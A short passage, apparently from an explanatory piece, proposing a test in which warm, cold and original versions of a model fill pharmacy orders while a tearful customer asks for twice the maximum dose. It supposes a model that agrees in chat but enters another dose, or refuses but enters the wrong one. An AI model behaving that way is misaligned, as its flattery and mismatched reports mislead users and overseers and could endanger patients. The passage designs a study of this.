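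Researchers could test for side effects by giving the original, warm and cold versions of a model the same job, such as filling pharmacy orders, and having a tearful customer ask for twice the maximum dose. They would have to check the order as well as the conversation, because the warm version might agree with the customer in the chat but enter the correct dose, or gently refuse but enter the wrong one.
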